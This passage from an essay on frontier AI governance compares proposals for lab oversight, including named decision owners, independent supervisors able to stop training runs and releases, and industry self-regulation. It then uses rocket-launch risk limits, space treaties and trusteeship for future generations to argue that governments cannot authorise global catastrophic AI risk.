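In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that every consequential decision at a lab should have a named owner. A record made before the lab acts would show who objected and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Each lab would have an independent supervisor, paid from a fund that all the labs contribute to. The supervisor could stop large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated test environment. Labs would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They would also commit in advance to finishing certain checks before their next step.

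This proposal covers training, which Anthropic's remedies leave out. It would also make people easier to hold responsible, because nobody can dismiss the person who overrode a warning without knowing who it was. But powers are useful only if someone is willing to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

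For now, they ask the labs only to publish their arrangements and figures. Later, labs would sign contracts letting the supervisor stop them, which would take effect only once enough labs had signed. They admit that a lab facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move its work elsewhere, and that lasting oversight will need a law. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own joint standards body, modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that, unlike the stockbrokers' body, the labs' body would not answer to a federal regulator.

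| Proposal | Outside review before the act | Power to refuse | Consent or representation | Removal for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic | Before release, but not before training | Over releases | Americans, through Congress | Fines and bans on release; leaders could keep their jobs |
| Landemore | None of individual models | None in law | People everywhere, if the selection is fair | Damage to reputation and exclusion from joint projects |
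| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Before training and release, once labs sign | Over both, once labs sign | None | Easier with named owners, but penalties need a law |

The proposals would work better together. An assembly could recommend a limit on acceptable risk, and legislatures could adopt it. A public agency could then refuse any training run or release that exceeded the limit, and a leader who went ahead anyway could lose the right to run a lab. A leader who complied would have public permission for whatever the agency had approved. If something still went wrong, the victims' complaint would be mainly about the limit. But the permission could not extend beyond the authority of the governments that granted it.

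### Rockets over other people's countries

Elon Musk needs a licence from the FAA to launch a rocket, but not to release an AI model. American rules limit the risk to the public from a launch to 0.0001 expected casualties, or about one death or serious injury per ten thousand launches. The release discussed earlier, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people, would carry 100 expected deaths, a million times that limit.

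Rockets and satellites pass over foreign countries, so a state can evidently permit a company to put foreigners at slight risk. Other governments have accepted this by treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and under a 1972 convention the launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

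A government could not authorise a serious risk of an AI catastrophe on the same terms, because no state could compensate the world afterwards and no treaty accepts the risk. A government also can't grant a permission it doesn't have, so if the United States may not expose Indonesians to such a risk itself, it can't permit Anthropic to do so. A state at war may sometimes endanger foreign civilians, for example by bombing an arms factory near their homes, but only if the harm is proportionate. A government that claimed frontier AI was just as necessary for national defence would have to meet the same condition, and an AI catastrophe would kill people in dozens of countries that threaten nobody, along with the citizens the government was trying to defend.

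A treaty that every government signed would go much further, but some of the signatories would be dictatorships, whose approval is poor evidence of what their subjects would accept. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can't give a government more power over their lives than they have themselves. He inferred that no government may destroy its subjects at will, because nobody has a right to destroy himself. Few philosophers still accept his view of suicide, and governments do approve vaccines that very occasionally kill someone. But they have that authority to protect their people, and it doesn't seem to cover gambling with all their lives for faster growth.

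People who haven't been born can't sign treaties or vote for the governments that do, but governments still act on their behalf, for example when choosing where to bury nuclear waste. The closest comparison is with a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. The trustee may take some risks, because uninvested money loses value, but may not risk the whole estate on one bet, especially while keeping a share of the winnings. Courts have sometimes enforced a similar limit. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of a climate law because parliament had left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of people who were then young.

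A trustee for future generations would also have little reason to hurry. If AI cures a disease in 2040 instead of 2035, everyone born after 2040 still gets the cure, but a catastrophe in 2035 might mean that nobody is born after 2040.
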